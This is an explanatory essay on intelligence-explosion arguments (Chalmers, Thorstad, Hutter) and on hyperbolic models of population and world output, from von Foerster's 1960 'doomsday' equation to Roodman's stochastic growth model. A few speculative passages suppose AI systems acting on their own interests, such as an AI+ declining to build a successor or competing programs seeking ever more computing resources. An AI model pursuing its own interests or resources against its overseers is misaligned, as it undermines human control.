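Chalmers then rebuilt the argument in stages. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban.

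He gave two main reasons to expect AI. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, ought to be able to do it faster. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a recent critic, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the predictions about what would happen next.

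Whether AI leads to AI+ depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems as a result. Ordinary reproduction is not obviously extendible, and neither is brain emulation, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the brain. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible, since people can usually find ways to improve a program or a learning algorithm. If the method that first reaches human level is extendible, or soon leads to one that is, AI+ follows by definition. An opponent could say that progress stops at human level, perhaps because human designers cannot build anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers cannot rule this out but finds it implausible.

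The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's chain plus an assumption that Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ exceeds its human makers by a factor d, each later generation exceeds the one before by at least the same factor, and n generations multiply capability by at least d^n. If d is 1.1, a hundredfold gain takes at most 49 generations. The thesis only has to hold until the chain reaches AI++.

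Human-level intelligence has no special role in this chain. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists an objection by the computer scientist Toby Walsh that believers in a singularity treat the human level as a critical threshold simply because they are human. Chalmers can reply that the threshold is the ability to design a better designer. A system well below human level could start the chain if it had that ability, but humans are the clearest candidates so far.

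### Diminishing returns

Chalmers regards the proportionality thesis as his most crucial assumption. In the example he uses to defend it, Alan Turing was only a relatively small step above an average human in design ability, yet Turing could design a computer and the average human could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the early days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it is not evidence about the fiftieth round of improvement. He also argues that the example confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design such a machine. Both objections seem right, and they leave the thesis with little direct support.

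Thorstad also argues that the thesis is probably false over the long run, because good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

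However, progress does not have to slow when productivity per researcher falls. Chips kept improving exponentially through that eighteen-fold drop because the industry put far more people and money into research. Thorstad calls this unsustainable, and it probably is when the researchers are human. But if AI systems did the research, each improvement would also add to the research effort. The outcome would then depend on whether that effort grows faster than the difficulty of making further improvements, which neither the fishing pond nor the Turing example can show.

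How quickly returns diminish also matters. Halving the gain each time produced a total gain of 21%. If the gains are instead 10%, then a half, a third and a quarter of 10%, and so on, capability grows without limit, but it takes more than 600 generations to double. Diminishing returns can therefore lead to an early halt, endless slow growth or something in between.

### What is supposed to explode?

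Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

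Some of this evidence depends on the choice of scale. Chess strength is usually measured in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Chalmers acknowledged that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure on which it fails. He restricts the argument to measures that match our intuitive sense of intelligence, but intuition is a poor guide to whether one system is 10% more intelligent than another.

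*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), an analysis by an AI theorist, gives an example in the opposite direction. Suppose perfect chess has a score of 1 and a program's score I rises steadily, reaching 1 at time 1. There is no explosion on this scale, but on the scale 1/(1 - I) the same program becomes infinitely intelligent at time 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible and thinks this mathematical singularity would probably involve no real explosion of intelligence.

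Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence. It requires some capacity G that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and another capacity H that we care about and that rises with G. This avoids the objection that intelligence is not a single thing. The problem of scale remains, since "proportionate" gains in programming ability still have to be measured in some unit. This version also raises the question of how much other abilities would improve along with programming ability. Programs might become vastly better at writing programs without becoming much better at making peace. Chalmers considers this an open question, though he suspects that excellent designers could build systems with abilities they lacked themselves.

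### Limits and bottlenecks

Intelligence might also have an upper limit. Hutter measures it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only a theoretical agent called AIXI gets the top score, and no real computer could run it, so actual systems could only approach that score. A limit does not matter much if it is far above us, and even near it, a tiny advantage might decide which of two rivals prevails, so the scale rules out an explosion only if taken at face value. Hutter doubts that humans are already close to the limit but says he cannot rule it out. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached it.

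Bottlenecks could slow the process long before it reached any ceiling. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can be sped up and the rest cannot, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power supplies, which nobody can quickly make thousands of times more efficient.

This is a good objection to an explosion that takes days or months, but Chalmers allows decades. Thorstad remarks that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would still take twenty years, which he considers too slow for the kind of explosion most advocates describe. Chalmers could accept that timetable. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to the recent philosophical criticism, similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly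 change AI's capabilities within a short time, in ways that matter for safety.

Chalmers expected motives to be the most likely obstacle. People might decide not to build AI+, or might prevent others from building it. An AI+ might also refuse to create a successor if it concluded that having one was not in its interests.

### More intelligence or more speed

Walsh also objects that a dog would never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thought. Chalmers distinguishes speed from intelligence, and thinks that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

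Hutter asks who would notice a singularity, and imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world with ever more computing power. If the extra power speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, they experience nothing unusual. They could detect the change only by observing our world, which would seem to slow down. If the extra power only adds inhabitants, no individual becomes faster, and each one's intelligence stays bounded because its computing power is limited. If the extra power speeds up the inhabitants but not their surroundings, they have more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, until a lack of information limits them.

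People outside would see the society speed up. For a while they could record events and replay them in slow motion, though they would fall further behind. Eventually their equipment would be unable to keep up, and the activity might look like random noise, as perfectly compressed data does. Hutter concludes that people inside and outside an intelligence explosion might both fail to recognise it, and he wonders in what sense it would then have happened.

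This puzzle arises mostly because the simulated society keeps to itself. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter is turned into increasingly efficient computers. In an outward explosion, computers of fixed efficiency take over more and more matter, and people would soon have to compete with them for resources. People might not be able to measure the intelligence behind such an expansion, but they would almost certainly notice its effects. The same would be true if the society stayed small but sent out cures for diseases or designs for machines. Anyone looking for evidence of an explosion should therefore look at what the systems accomplish in the outside world.

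### The prediction horizon

Vinge argued for a prediction horizon partly by analogy. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. In a passage Sandberg quotes, Vinge wrote that machines running such experiments at much higher speeds would take us into a regime as different from our past as we are from the lower animals.

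The analogy is a reason to expect a great change, but not to think that the change would be wholly unpredictable. A weak chess player cannot name a champion's next move, but can predict who will win. Bostrom similarly replies to Vinge that if a superintelligence's values shape what it does, anyone who knew those values could predict roughly where events would end up without knowing the route. This reply is weaker if nobody knows which values the first superintelligence will have. If several such systems competed, people could also use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. Hutter, for example, argues that competition would leave a society made up mostly of programs that seek more computing resources.

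Kay Hamacher derived a prediction horizon from an ordinary market, without any superhuman minds. Sandberg describes the model, which belongs to a family that economists call cobweb models. Producers bring a quantity q to market, and buyers' demand D sets the price. Producers then use their supply curve S to choose the next quantity:

p(t+1) = D(q(t)), and q(t+1) = S^(-1)(p(t+1))

Depending on the shapes of the two curves, the market may settle down, repeat a cycle or become chaotic. In the chaotic case, a small error in the starting figures grows exponentially, at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent. Suppose errors double every round, a forecaster knows today's quantity to within 0.1%, and a forecast is useless once it is off by 10%. The forecast then fails after six or seven rounds. Measurements a thousand times more precise would add only about ten rounds. When Hamacher changed the model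 to imitate one product replacing another, such limits on forecasting became more likely.

This argument is more exact than Vinge's but supports a different conclusion. Chaos makes the price in a particular round unpredictable, but the range of prices may remain perfectly predictable. The horizon also lies a certain number of rounds ahead, so faster technology would bring it closer in calendar time only if it shortened the rounds. Sandberg points out that experts are usually poor at long-term forecasting even without a singularity. Forecasting therefore already has a horizon, and evidence for Vinge's claim would have to show that it is moving closer.

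### Overtaking without acceleration

In the overtaking model, which Sandberg calls "linear takeover", machine ability rises steadily, as a + bt, and passes quickly through a narrow range of human ability. Objections about diminishing returns to self-improvement do not apply to this argument, because it does not require machines to improve themselves.

The argument depends on how narrow the human range is. Machines cross the range in a time equal to its width divided by b. On the scale used earlier, machines that gained two points a year crossed a range from 90 to 110 in ten years. If human ability ran from 50 to 150 instead, they would enter the range in year 25 and take fifty years to cross it, which would give plenty of warning. The width probably differs from task to task, and the model provides no way to measure it. The model also assumes that progress does not slow down near the human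 level.

The sudden jump an onlooker would perceive might be partly real. Sandberg suggests that a machine's power to affect the world, and not just our impression of its intelligence, could rise exponentially with its underlying ability. If either one doubles with every seven points of ability, and ability rises by two points a year, about half of the entire rise up to the human range would come in the last three and a half years. Better tests would remove the surprise if only our impressions follow this curve, but if practical effects follow it too, the jump would be real even though the underlying progress was steady.

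### New levels of control

Turchin and Heylighen argue by analogy with biology that a metasystem transition is coming. Cells joined into bodies and animals into societies, they reason, so humans and their technology could also come under a new level of control. According to Sandberg, such control does little more than coordinate the parts at first, but it becomes more effective as the whole develops.

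Heylighen proposes a mechanism for acceleration in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*. Wherever resources are limited, competition favours methods that do more with less. Cheaper transport and communication then let people coordinate over longer distances. People also influence one another through what they leave in a shared medium. For example, a published solution saves others the work of finding it. A better medium helps people innovate, and some of their innovations improve the medium. As evidence of acceleration, Heylighen cites a review showing that the speed of information transmission has grown much faster than exponentially over the past two centuries.

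That is evidence of better communication, but not of a new level of control. People who share a network can still pursue their own aims and use it to organise against one another. The biological analogy also has a gap. Natural selection could favour well-integrated bodies because many bodies competed, but there is only one global society. Heylighen's argument would need some other force, such as deliberate planning, to replace selection at that level.

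Even a successful merger might not be very intelligent. Hutter notes that ant colonies seem smarter than single ants, but says it is not obvious how far this scales. He also sees no clear link between the number of individuals involved in a decision and the quality of the result. Sandberg also asks whether similar conditions would lead to similar forms of organisation. If they would not, past transitions are little guide to what a future one would look like.

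### How fast?

None of these arguments gives a rate by itself. Good's chain gives the order of the machines but not the time between them. Chalmers acknowledges that his proof of AI++ leaves out the words "soon after", and he restores them by adding the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than our brains. Hamacher measures his horizon in market rounds. The overtaking model gives no value for its rate b, and the metasystem transition has no time scale.

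Chalmers's reasoning about design ability leaves out the generation time, which Ord makes explicit by pairing every level of capability with a date. The 49 generations that gave a hundredfold gain would take about four years at one month each and 98 years at two years each. The reasoning is the same in both cases, but only the shorter timetable clearly satisfies Chalmers's definition of "soon after".

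## Did human population follow a curve that reaches infinity?

None of those arguments included a growth rate, but one can be calculated for human population from estimates that go back thousands of years. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot used such estimates to calculate a date on which the number of people would become infinite. All three were researchers in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Von Foerster was a physicist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves, and Mora and Amiot were his students.

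### The doomsday equation

Biologists often describe a population in a limited space, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle, with the logistic curve, in which growth slows as crowding makes food scarcer. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) suggested that human populations might not follow this curve. Unlike flies, which can only compete, people can communicate and form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect playing a single game against nature. A larger coalition might play it better, so the growth rate could rise with the number of people instead of falling.

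In their model the growth rate, which is births minus deaths per person, depends on a power of the population L:

(dL/dt)/L = aL^(1/m)

The solution is a hyperbola, L = C/(T - t)^m, which reaches infinity at the date T. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, ranging from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and obtained

L = 179 billion/(2026.87 - t)^0.990

The typical error was about 7%. Because the exponent is so close to 1, population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes about half the remaining time.

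The decimal .87 corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026, von Foerster's 115th birthday. The fit had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, from 2021 to 2032, so it could not justify naming a particular day, and the choice of his birthday was probably a joke.

Von Foerster and colleagues added that Charlemagne, with the population figures of his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If the curve is right, this shows how the error shrinks as the data approach T, but it is not evidence that the curve is right. They also ran the equation backwards, for fun. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is plausible, but it puts the first human some 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

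Von Foerster and his co-authors did not expect famine, since technology had always kept up with population growth. Instead, they wrote, our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death". MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, a history based on von Foerster's papers, reports that in an earlier version people were going to "choke". TIME (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe this literally and wanted to draw attention to the need for birth control. The paper itself proposed a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population, which would hold the average family to just over two children.

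### A forecast that outlasted its critics

Critics responded within months. *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961) began an exchange of letters in *Science*, and Ansley Coale, a leading demographer at Princeton, joined later that year. MacEachern's SciTechDaily article *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) quotes letters that called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd".

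One objection from demographers, reported in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), was that a population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to produce a baby. This is true, but the equation does not require such a doubling until the spring of 2025. Birth rates impose an earlier limit. Few countries have ever recorded much more than 50 births a year per 1,000 people, so even if nobody died, growth could hardly exceed 5% a year. The equation passes that rate early in 2007. The demographers were right that the curve had to fail before its predicted date, but biological limits alone would have allowed it to continue for more than forty years.

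Harold Dorn, another demographer, wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", but it did not. The table compares the equation's mid-year values with United Nations estimates, in billions.

| Year | Equation | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
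| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For three decades, the equation underestimated world population. Umpleby's list of follow-up articles in *Papers on World Population* includes a note he published in *Science* as late as 1987, titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), says that the hyperbola consistently beat conventional projections, which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s.

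Writers disagree about when the curve failed. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) describes the divergence as evident from the late 1970s, while MacEachern dates it to about 1993. The dates differ mostly because the growth rate fell below the equation's prediction before total population did. The equation's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining before it reaches infinity, or 1.9% in 1975, and the actual rate fell below it at about that time. But population had grown faster than the equation predicted in the 1950s and 1960s, so the total stayed above the curve until 1993.

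### Kremer's model

Von Foerster used coalitions to explain why growth might accelerate, but he did not explain how cooperation led to more people. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a more definite mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He combined Thomas Malthus's idea that population grows until it reaches the limit of its food supply with the idea that more people make more inventions.

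Output Y depends on technology A, the number of people L and a fixed amount of land, which the equation leaves out because it never changes:

Y = AL^α, with α between 0 and 1

Income per person is Y/L, or A/L^(1-α). It falls as people crowd onto the land, because each has less of it to work with. Kremer assumed that whenever income rises above a subsistence level y*, families raise more children until income is back at y*. Setting income equal to y* gives the population that a technology can support:

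L = (A/y*)^(1/(1-α))

Better technology therefore increases the population without making people richer. If α is 2/3, a 1% improvement supports about 3% more people. In general, the growth rate of L is the growth rate of A divided by 1 - α.

The remaining assumption concerns where technology comes from. Suppose that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something useful, and that an invention costs no more to make if a million people will use it than if ten will. A population twice as large then has twice as many inventors, all of whose ideas reach everyone, so technology grows twice as fast:

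(dA/dt)/A = gL

Putting the two growth rates together,

dL/dt = (g/(1-α))L^2

This is hyperbolic growth, and it requires both halves of the model. With a constant flow of inventions, a Malthusian population would grow exponentially at most. If births did not respond to income, more inventions would make people richer without adding inventors. Kremer also worked out versions in which ideas get harder to find as technology advances. This lowers the exponent, but the population still reaches infinity in finite time as long as the effect is not too strong.

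### Testing it on a million years

Kremer collected estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990 and compared the growth rate over each interval with the population at its start. The growth rate rose by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people, and population alone accounted for about 90% of the variation in growth rates. The constants in the 1960 equation imply almost the same increase, 0.55 points per billion.

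The result is less impressive than the time span suggests. Kremer's figure of 125,000 people in one million BC is an estimate based on how sparsely foragers live, and most of the other figures from before modern times are also rough. Growth was so close to zero for nearly the whole period that the early points are bunched together in one corner of the graph. The slope comes mainly from the last few centuries, when population, trade, literacy and science all rose together, and a correlation cannot show which of them was responsible.

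The shape of the curve also weakens the claim that one hyperbola covers two millennia. On a hyperbola, the growth rate is m/(T - t), so its inverse, (T - t)/m, falls in a straight line to zero at T, the date of the infinity. Plotting the inverse growth rate against time therefore shows where the hyperbola begins and ends without assuming it in advance. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues did this with a series of 206 points. They found that a hyperbola fits very well for about 290 years, up to the 1960s, and still puts the infinity in 2026. Starting in 12,000 BC, there were two long stretches of roughly exponential growth, the later one about 4.5 times as fast. Population then stayed near 200 million for over 500 years in Roman times. They built the series by smoothing scattered estimates, which can distort growth rates. Some of these bends may therefore not be real, although smoothing would be unlikely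 to produce the long Roman plateau.

Kremer's other test compares population density across regions, so it does not depend on a world total. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut the land bridges between regions that had shared roughly the same technology. The larger regions had more people, so they should have invented more and become more densely populated by 1500, when Europeans were beginning to reconnect the regions.

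| Region | People per square kilometre around 1500 |
|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 4.9 |
| The Americas | 0.4 |
| Australia | 0.03 |
| Tasmania | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Flinders Island, near Tasmania | 0 (the inhabitants had died out) |

The order is nearly what the model predicts, although the range for Tasmania is too wide to place it below Australia. This is better evidence than the long time series, because a trend that affected the whole world equally could not explain why the regions diverged. But there are only five regions, and they differed in more than size. Much of Australia is desert, and, as the geographer Jared Diamond has stressed, Eurasia had more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate. Either difference might explain much of the gap. The test makes it more likely that the number of people mattered, but it does not show how much.

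### Curves that avoid the infinity

Once growth had begun to slow, several researchers looked for an equation that kept the historical acceleration but did not blow up. The political scientist Rein Taagepera had modelled people and skills as reinforcing each other, with limited resources as a brake, in 1979. In 2014 he proposed a formula for population in billions:

L = 3.83/[log(1.28 + e^((1980 - t)/22.9))]^0.70

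Long before 1980, the exponential term is far larger than 1.28, so the logarithm is close to (1980 - t)/22.9 and the formula behaves like a hyperbola with an exponent of 0.70. Long after 1980, the exponential term approaches zero and population levels off at 10.2 billion. The formula gives 8.0 billion for 2025, which is close to the actual population. However, it has five adjustable constants, compared with three in the 1960 equation, and Taagepera could choose them knowing that growth had slowed.

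The Russian physicist Sergey Kapitza changed as little as possible. If the exponent is exactly 1, the hyperbola rises at a speed of C/(T - t)^2, which becomes infinite when t reaches T. In 1996 he added a constant to the denominator:

dL/dt = C/((T - t)^2 + τ^2)

The denominator can no longer reach zero. Kapitza put T at 2007 and τ at 42 years, and interpreted τ as a characteristic time of human life, reasoning that a population cannot change much faster than its members are born, grow up and have children. With his value of 186 billion for C, population grows fastest in 2007, by about 105 million a year, and eventually approaches πC/τ, or 13.9 billion. His argument gives a reason why the acceleration must stop but doesn't explain why couples would choose smaller families. The curve gives 8.8 billion for 2025, which is already somewhat too high.

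Andrey Korotayev, Artemy Malkov and Daria Khaltourina did include a cause in 2006. In their model, S is the surplus each person produces above subsistence, and E is the share of people who can read:

dL/dt = aSL(1 - E)

dS/dt = bLS

dE/dt = cSE(1 - E)

While hardly anyone can read, 1 - E is close to 1. Surplus then rises by a fixed amount, b/a, with each extra person, so S becomes roughly proportional to L and the first equation turns into Kremer's dL/dt proportional to L^2. But surplus also pays for schools. As literacy spreads, especially among women, people have fewer children, and population growth stops when E reaches 1. Unlike τ, literacy can be measured separately. The model's weakness is that population can level off but never fall, whereas fertility in many highly literate countries is now below replacement level.

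Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, based his 1995 model on the planet's carrying capacity, the number of people it can support, rather than on births. Each additional person changes that capacity by an amount c. If c is above 1, each person adds room for more than one person, and population grows faster than exponentially. If c is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, population levels off. Cohen let c shrink as population rises, since later arrivals have fewer untouched resources to work with. A single equation can then produce acceleration followed by a plateau.

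These four models all describe the past reasonably well, yet they disagree by several billion about the future.

### Why births stopped following income

The acceleration ended because of the demographic transition, the change from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, and birth rates follow a few decades later. In between, couples have as many children as before but many more of those children survive, so the population grows very fast.

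In an interview for News.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026*, demographer Dalkhat Ediev attributes the strong population growth of recent centuries mainly to falling mortality, especially among children. Cutting child deaths from 40% to 20% adds many future parents, but once nearly all children survive, further reductions can add very few. Growth could then have kept accelerating only if women had ever more children, which biology limits, and women instead had fewer. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* lists the usual explanations for this decline, including easier access to contraception, women's education and employment, and the move to cities.

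Falling birth rates at high incomes break the Malthusian step in Kremer's model, so he let population growth rise with income among the poor and fall with income among the rich. As long as technology improves slowly, extra births absorb every gain and income stays at subsistence. But technology grows faster as population rises, and at some point families cannot have children fast enough to keep up. Income then rises above subsistence, and once it is high enough, birth rates fall. In this model, prosperity was bound to end hyperbolic growth if famine or crowding did not end it earlier.

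World population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, three years after the doomsday article, and has since fallen below 1%. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts the present population at around 8.3 billion and quotes Cohen on von Foerster: "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." The United Nations projected in 2024 that the population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly decline. According to Südostschweiz (2026), fertility in more than half of all countries and territories was already below replacement level that year.

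MacEachern suggests that the forecast failed because the world began to do what von Foerster had recommended. In a sense it did, since the article had called for halving the birth rate, and the global rate is now slightly less than half of what it was in 1960. But this mostly happened without a peoplo-stat. Although some governments, most notably China's, pressed or forced couples to have fewer children, birth rates also fell steeply in countries whose governments did neither.

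### The date arrives

Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports that on the predicted Friday, researchers at a "Doomsday Conference" in a Vienna palace debated whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it. Birchenall, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, had published his retrospective in *Science* in October. He found nothing wrong with the mathematics. In his view, the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a universal law.

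Birchenall's best evidence is his calculation that someone in 200 BC who extrapolated the growth that followed the invention of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. The method would therefore also have failed long before 1960, and forecasters who looked further back might have suspected that the acceleration they saw in 1960 would end too. Birchenall also parodied the method by extending Japan's present population decline to the whole world, which would then be empty by Tuesday, 5 May 3108. Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione* reports that he would apply the same caution to AI, whose current pace may be real and important without being the start of endless acceleration.

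The warning about extrapolating curves is fair, but it does not settle whether Kremer was right about ideas. In his model, more people produce more technology, and better technology produces more people. The demographic transition broke the second link. If the first had failed instead, technology would have stagnated, families would have kept having as many children as they could feed, and most people would still be living at subsistence. In fact, incomes rose and births fell. This refutes the extrapolation to 2026 and the claim that population growth must keep accelerating, but not the claim that more people produce more ideas. That claim has not gained much support either, because population stopped being a good measure of technology once births no longer followed income.

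In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, Alexander (2019) also concludes that the loop could start again if something other than births turned wealth into researchers. He thinks AI might do this, since money can buy computers that do research. Families' preference for fewer children, which stopped the old loop, would not affect the new one.

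## Does the record of world output point to a singularity?

Once births stopped rising with income, population no longer showed how fast an economy was growing. World output, the value of everything people produce in a year, rises with both population and living standards, so several researchers have fitted curves to it instead.

### How anyone knows what the ancient world produced

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so researchers estimate it by multiplying population by average income. The evidence on early incomes is very thin. The main source is the British economist Angus Maddison, who published world figures for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and several later dates. Others fill the gaps by inferring income from population.

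David Roodman was an economist at the American grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy when he wrote *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He assumes an income per person of $400 a year, in 1990 prices, for 10,000 BC and every earlier date, because that was Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Between Maddison's dates up to 1500, he lets income rise and fall with population. This can make income move in the wrong direction. Historians think Europeans became richer after the Black Death, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls between 1300 and 1400 because population fell.

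The economic historian Brad De Long built an earlier series that goes back to one million BC. He assumed that the relation between income and population growth from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War had always held. For the years 1 to 1000, his method gives a substantial rise in income, whereas Maddison later estimated a slight fall.

In Roodman's series, population grew about 110-fold between 10,000 BC and 1500, while income per person grew less than 1.6-fold. Measured in doublings, population therefore accounts for nine-tenths of the growth in output. A curve fitted to output before 1500 largely reproduces the population curve, so a good fit adds little independent evidence. The population estimates also aren't independent of each other, because authors have copied and adjusted earlier figures. One set of error margins that Roodman uses falls from 100% either way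 for 10,000 BC to 75% for the year 1 and 25% for 1700.

These growth rates follow from his figures:

| Period | Growth of world output per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BC | 0.005% | 15,000 |
| 5000 BC to AD 1 | 0.07% | 950 |
| 1 to 1000 | 0.04% | 1,600 |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.17% | 420 |
| 1500 to 1820 | 0.3% | 220 |
| 1820 to 1870 | 0.8% | 82 |
| 1870 to 1913 | 2.1% | 33 |
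| 1913 to 1950 | 1.8% | 39 |
| 1950 to 1973 | 4.8% | 14 |
| 1973 to 2019 | 3.3% | 21 |

Growth has sped up over the whole period, but not steadily. It averaged 0.08% from the year 1 to 1500, hardly more than in the five thousand years before. That long level stretch has to be treated as noise if a smooth curve is fitted to the record, but it can be one of the eras in a model that divides growth into separate eras.

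### Three eras of exponential growth

The economist Robin Hanson chose separate eras. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he first wrote in 1998, describes history as three modes of growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. Each mode grows at a constant rate, and a new one takes over when it has outgrown the old. If x and y are the outputs of two modes, he combines them as

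Y = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two outputs add up. A larger a makes the changeover more abrupt, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. Hanson fitted this model to De Long's series after replacing the oldest population figures.

| Mode | Doubling time | Date at which it became the larger part |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
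| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The change to farming was sharp (*a* = 2.4). Hanson suggests this was because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. The change to industry was slow (*a* = 0.094), perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and better industry improved farming. Hanson's formula had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But his formula has eight adjustable constants and a simple hyperbola has three, so some of that advantage was guaranteed.

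World output doubled 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another jump of similar size followed, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to 9 days (246 times as fast) or 16 days (144 times as fast). Hanson pictured such a change becoming noticeable in 2041. By 2047, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

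Three modes provide only two jumps, which are very little evidence about the size of a third. If the logarithms of the jumps come from a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread, the standard 95% range for the next doubling time runs from 49 minutes to 12 years. At the upper end, growth would be slower than in the industrial mode. Hanson also considers the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, as a possible earlier mode. Including it narrows the range to between 3 and 57 days, but he concedes that brain size isn't a form of output. Both ranges assume that there will be another jump.

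The length of the first mode is doubtful too. Hanson relied on an estimate of half a million people between one million and 500,000 BC, but Roodman noticed that the source's own figures for density and inhabited area multiply to 9.65 million. If the larger figure were right, population would have shrunk before farming began, and there would be no steady hunting mode to measure. However, Hanson's model also implies that growth sped up gradually before farming, with no separate revolution 50,000 years ago. His Overcoming Bias post *Testing My Growth Model* cites archaeological finds of early stone-tipped spears and settlements that fit this.

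Hanson also tested the model by fitting it only to data up to 1900. It then predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but output actually grew 37-fold. The estimated doubling time of the industrial mode barely changed, but the changeover moved from 2020 to about 2060. He concluded that the method is worse at predicting timing than growth rates. In the abstract of a later version, from December 2000, he wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, which seems about right.

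### A hyperbola with chance in it

Roodman wanted to know whether the uneven growth in the record could be random variation around a single accelerating path. Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a curve through the data and treated the gaps as errors. That leaves out how history works, because a plague or an early invention changes the level from which all later growth starts. He therefore put chance into the growth equation itself:

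dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σY^(1+B/2) dW

The first term is growth from reinvested output, including investment in new technology. The second is decay at a constant rate, since δ turns out to be negative. In the third, dW is a tiny random step up or down, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Without shocks, the growth rate is sY^B + δ. Growth is exponential if B is zero, but there is a finite-time singularity if B is above zero and Y starts high enough for growth from reinvestment to exceed decay.

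Using data from 10,000 BC onward, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. If the small decay term is ignored, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. He ran the equation forward from 2019 many times with different random shocks, and the median date at which output became infinite was 2047. The chance that output would never become infinite was about one in 10^69, assuming the equation holds forever. Roodman regards the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than economists usually assume. In a related model where production uses up natural resources, output shot up and then collapsed to zero.

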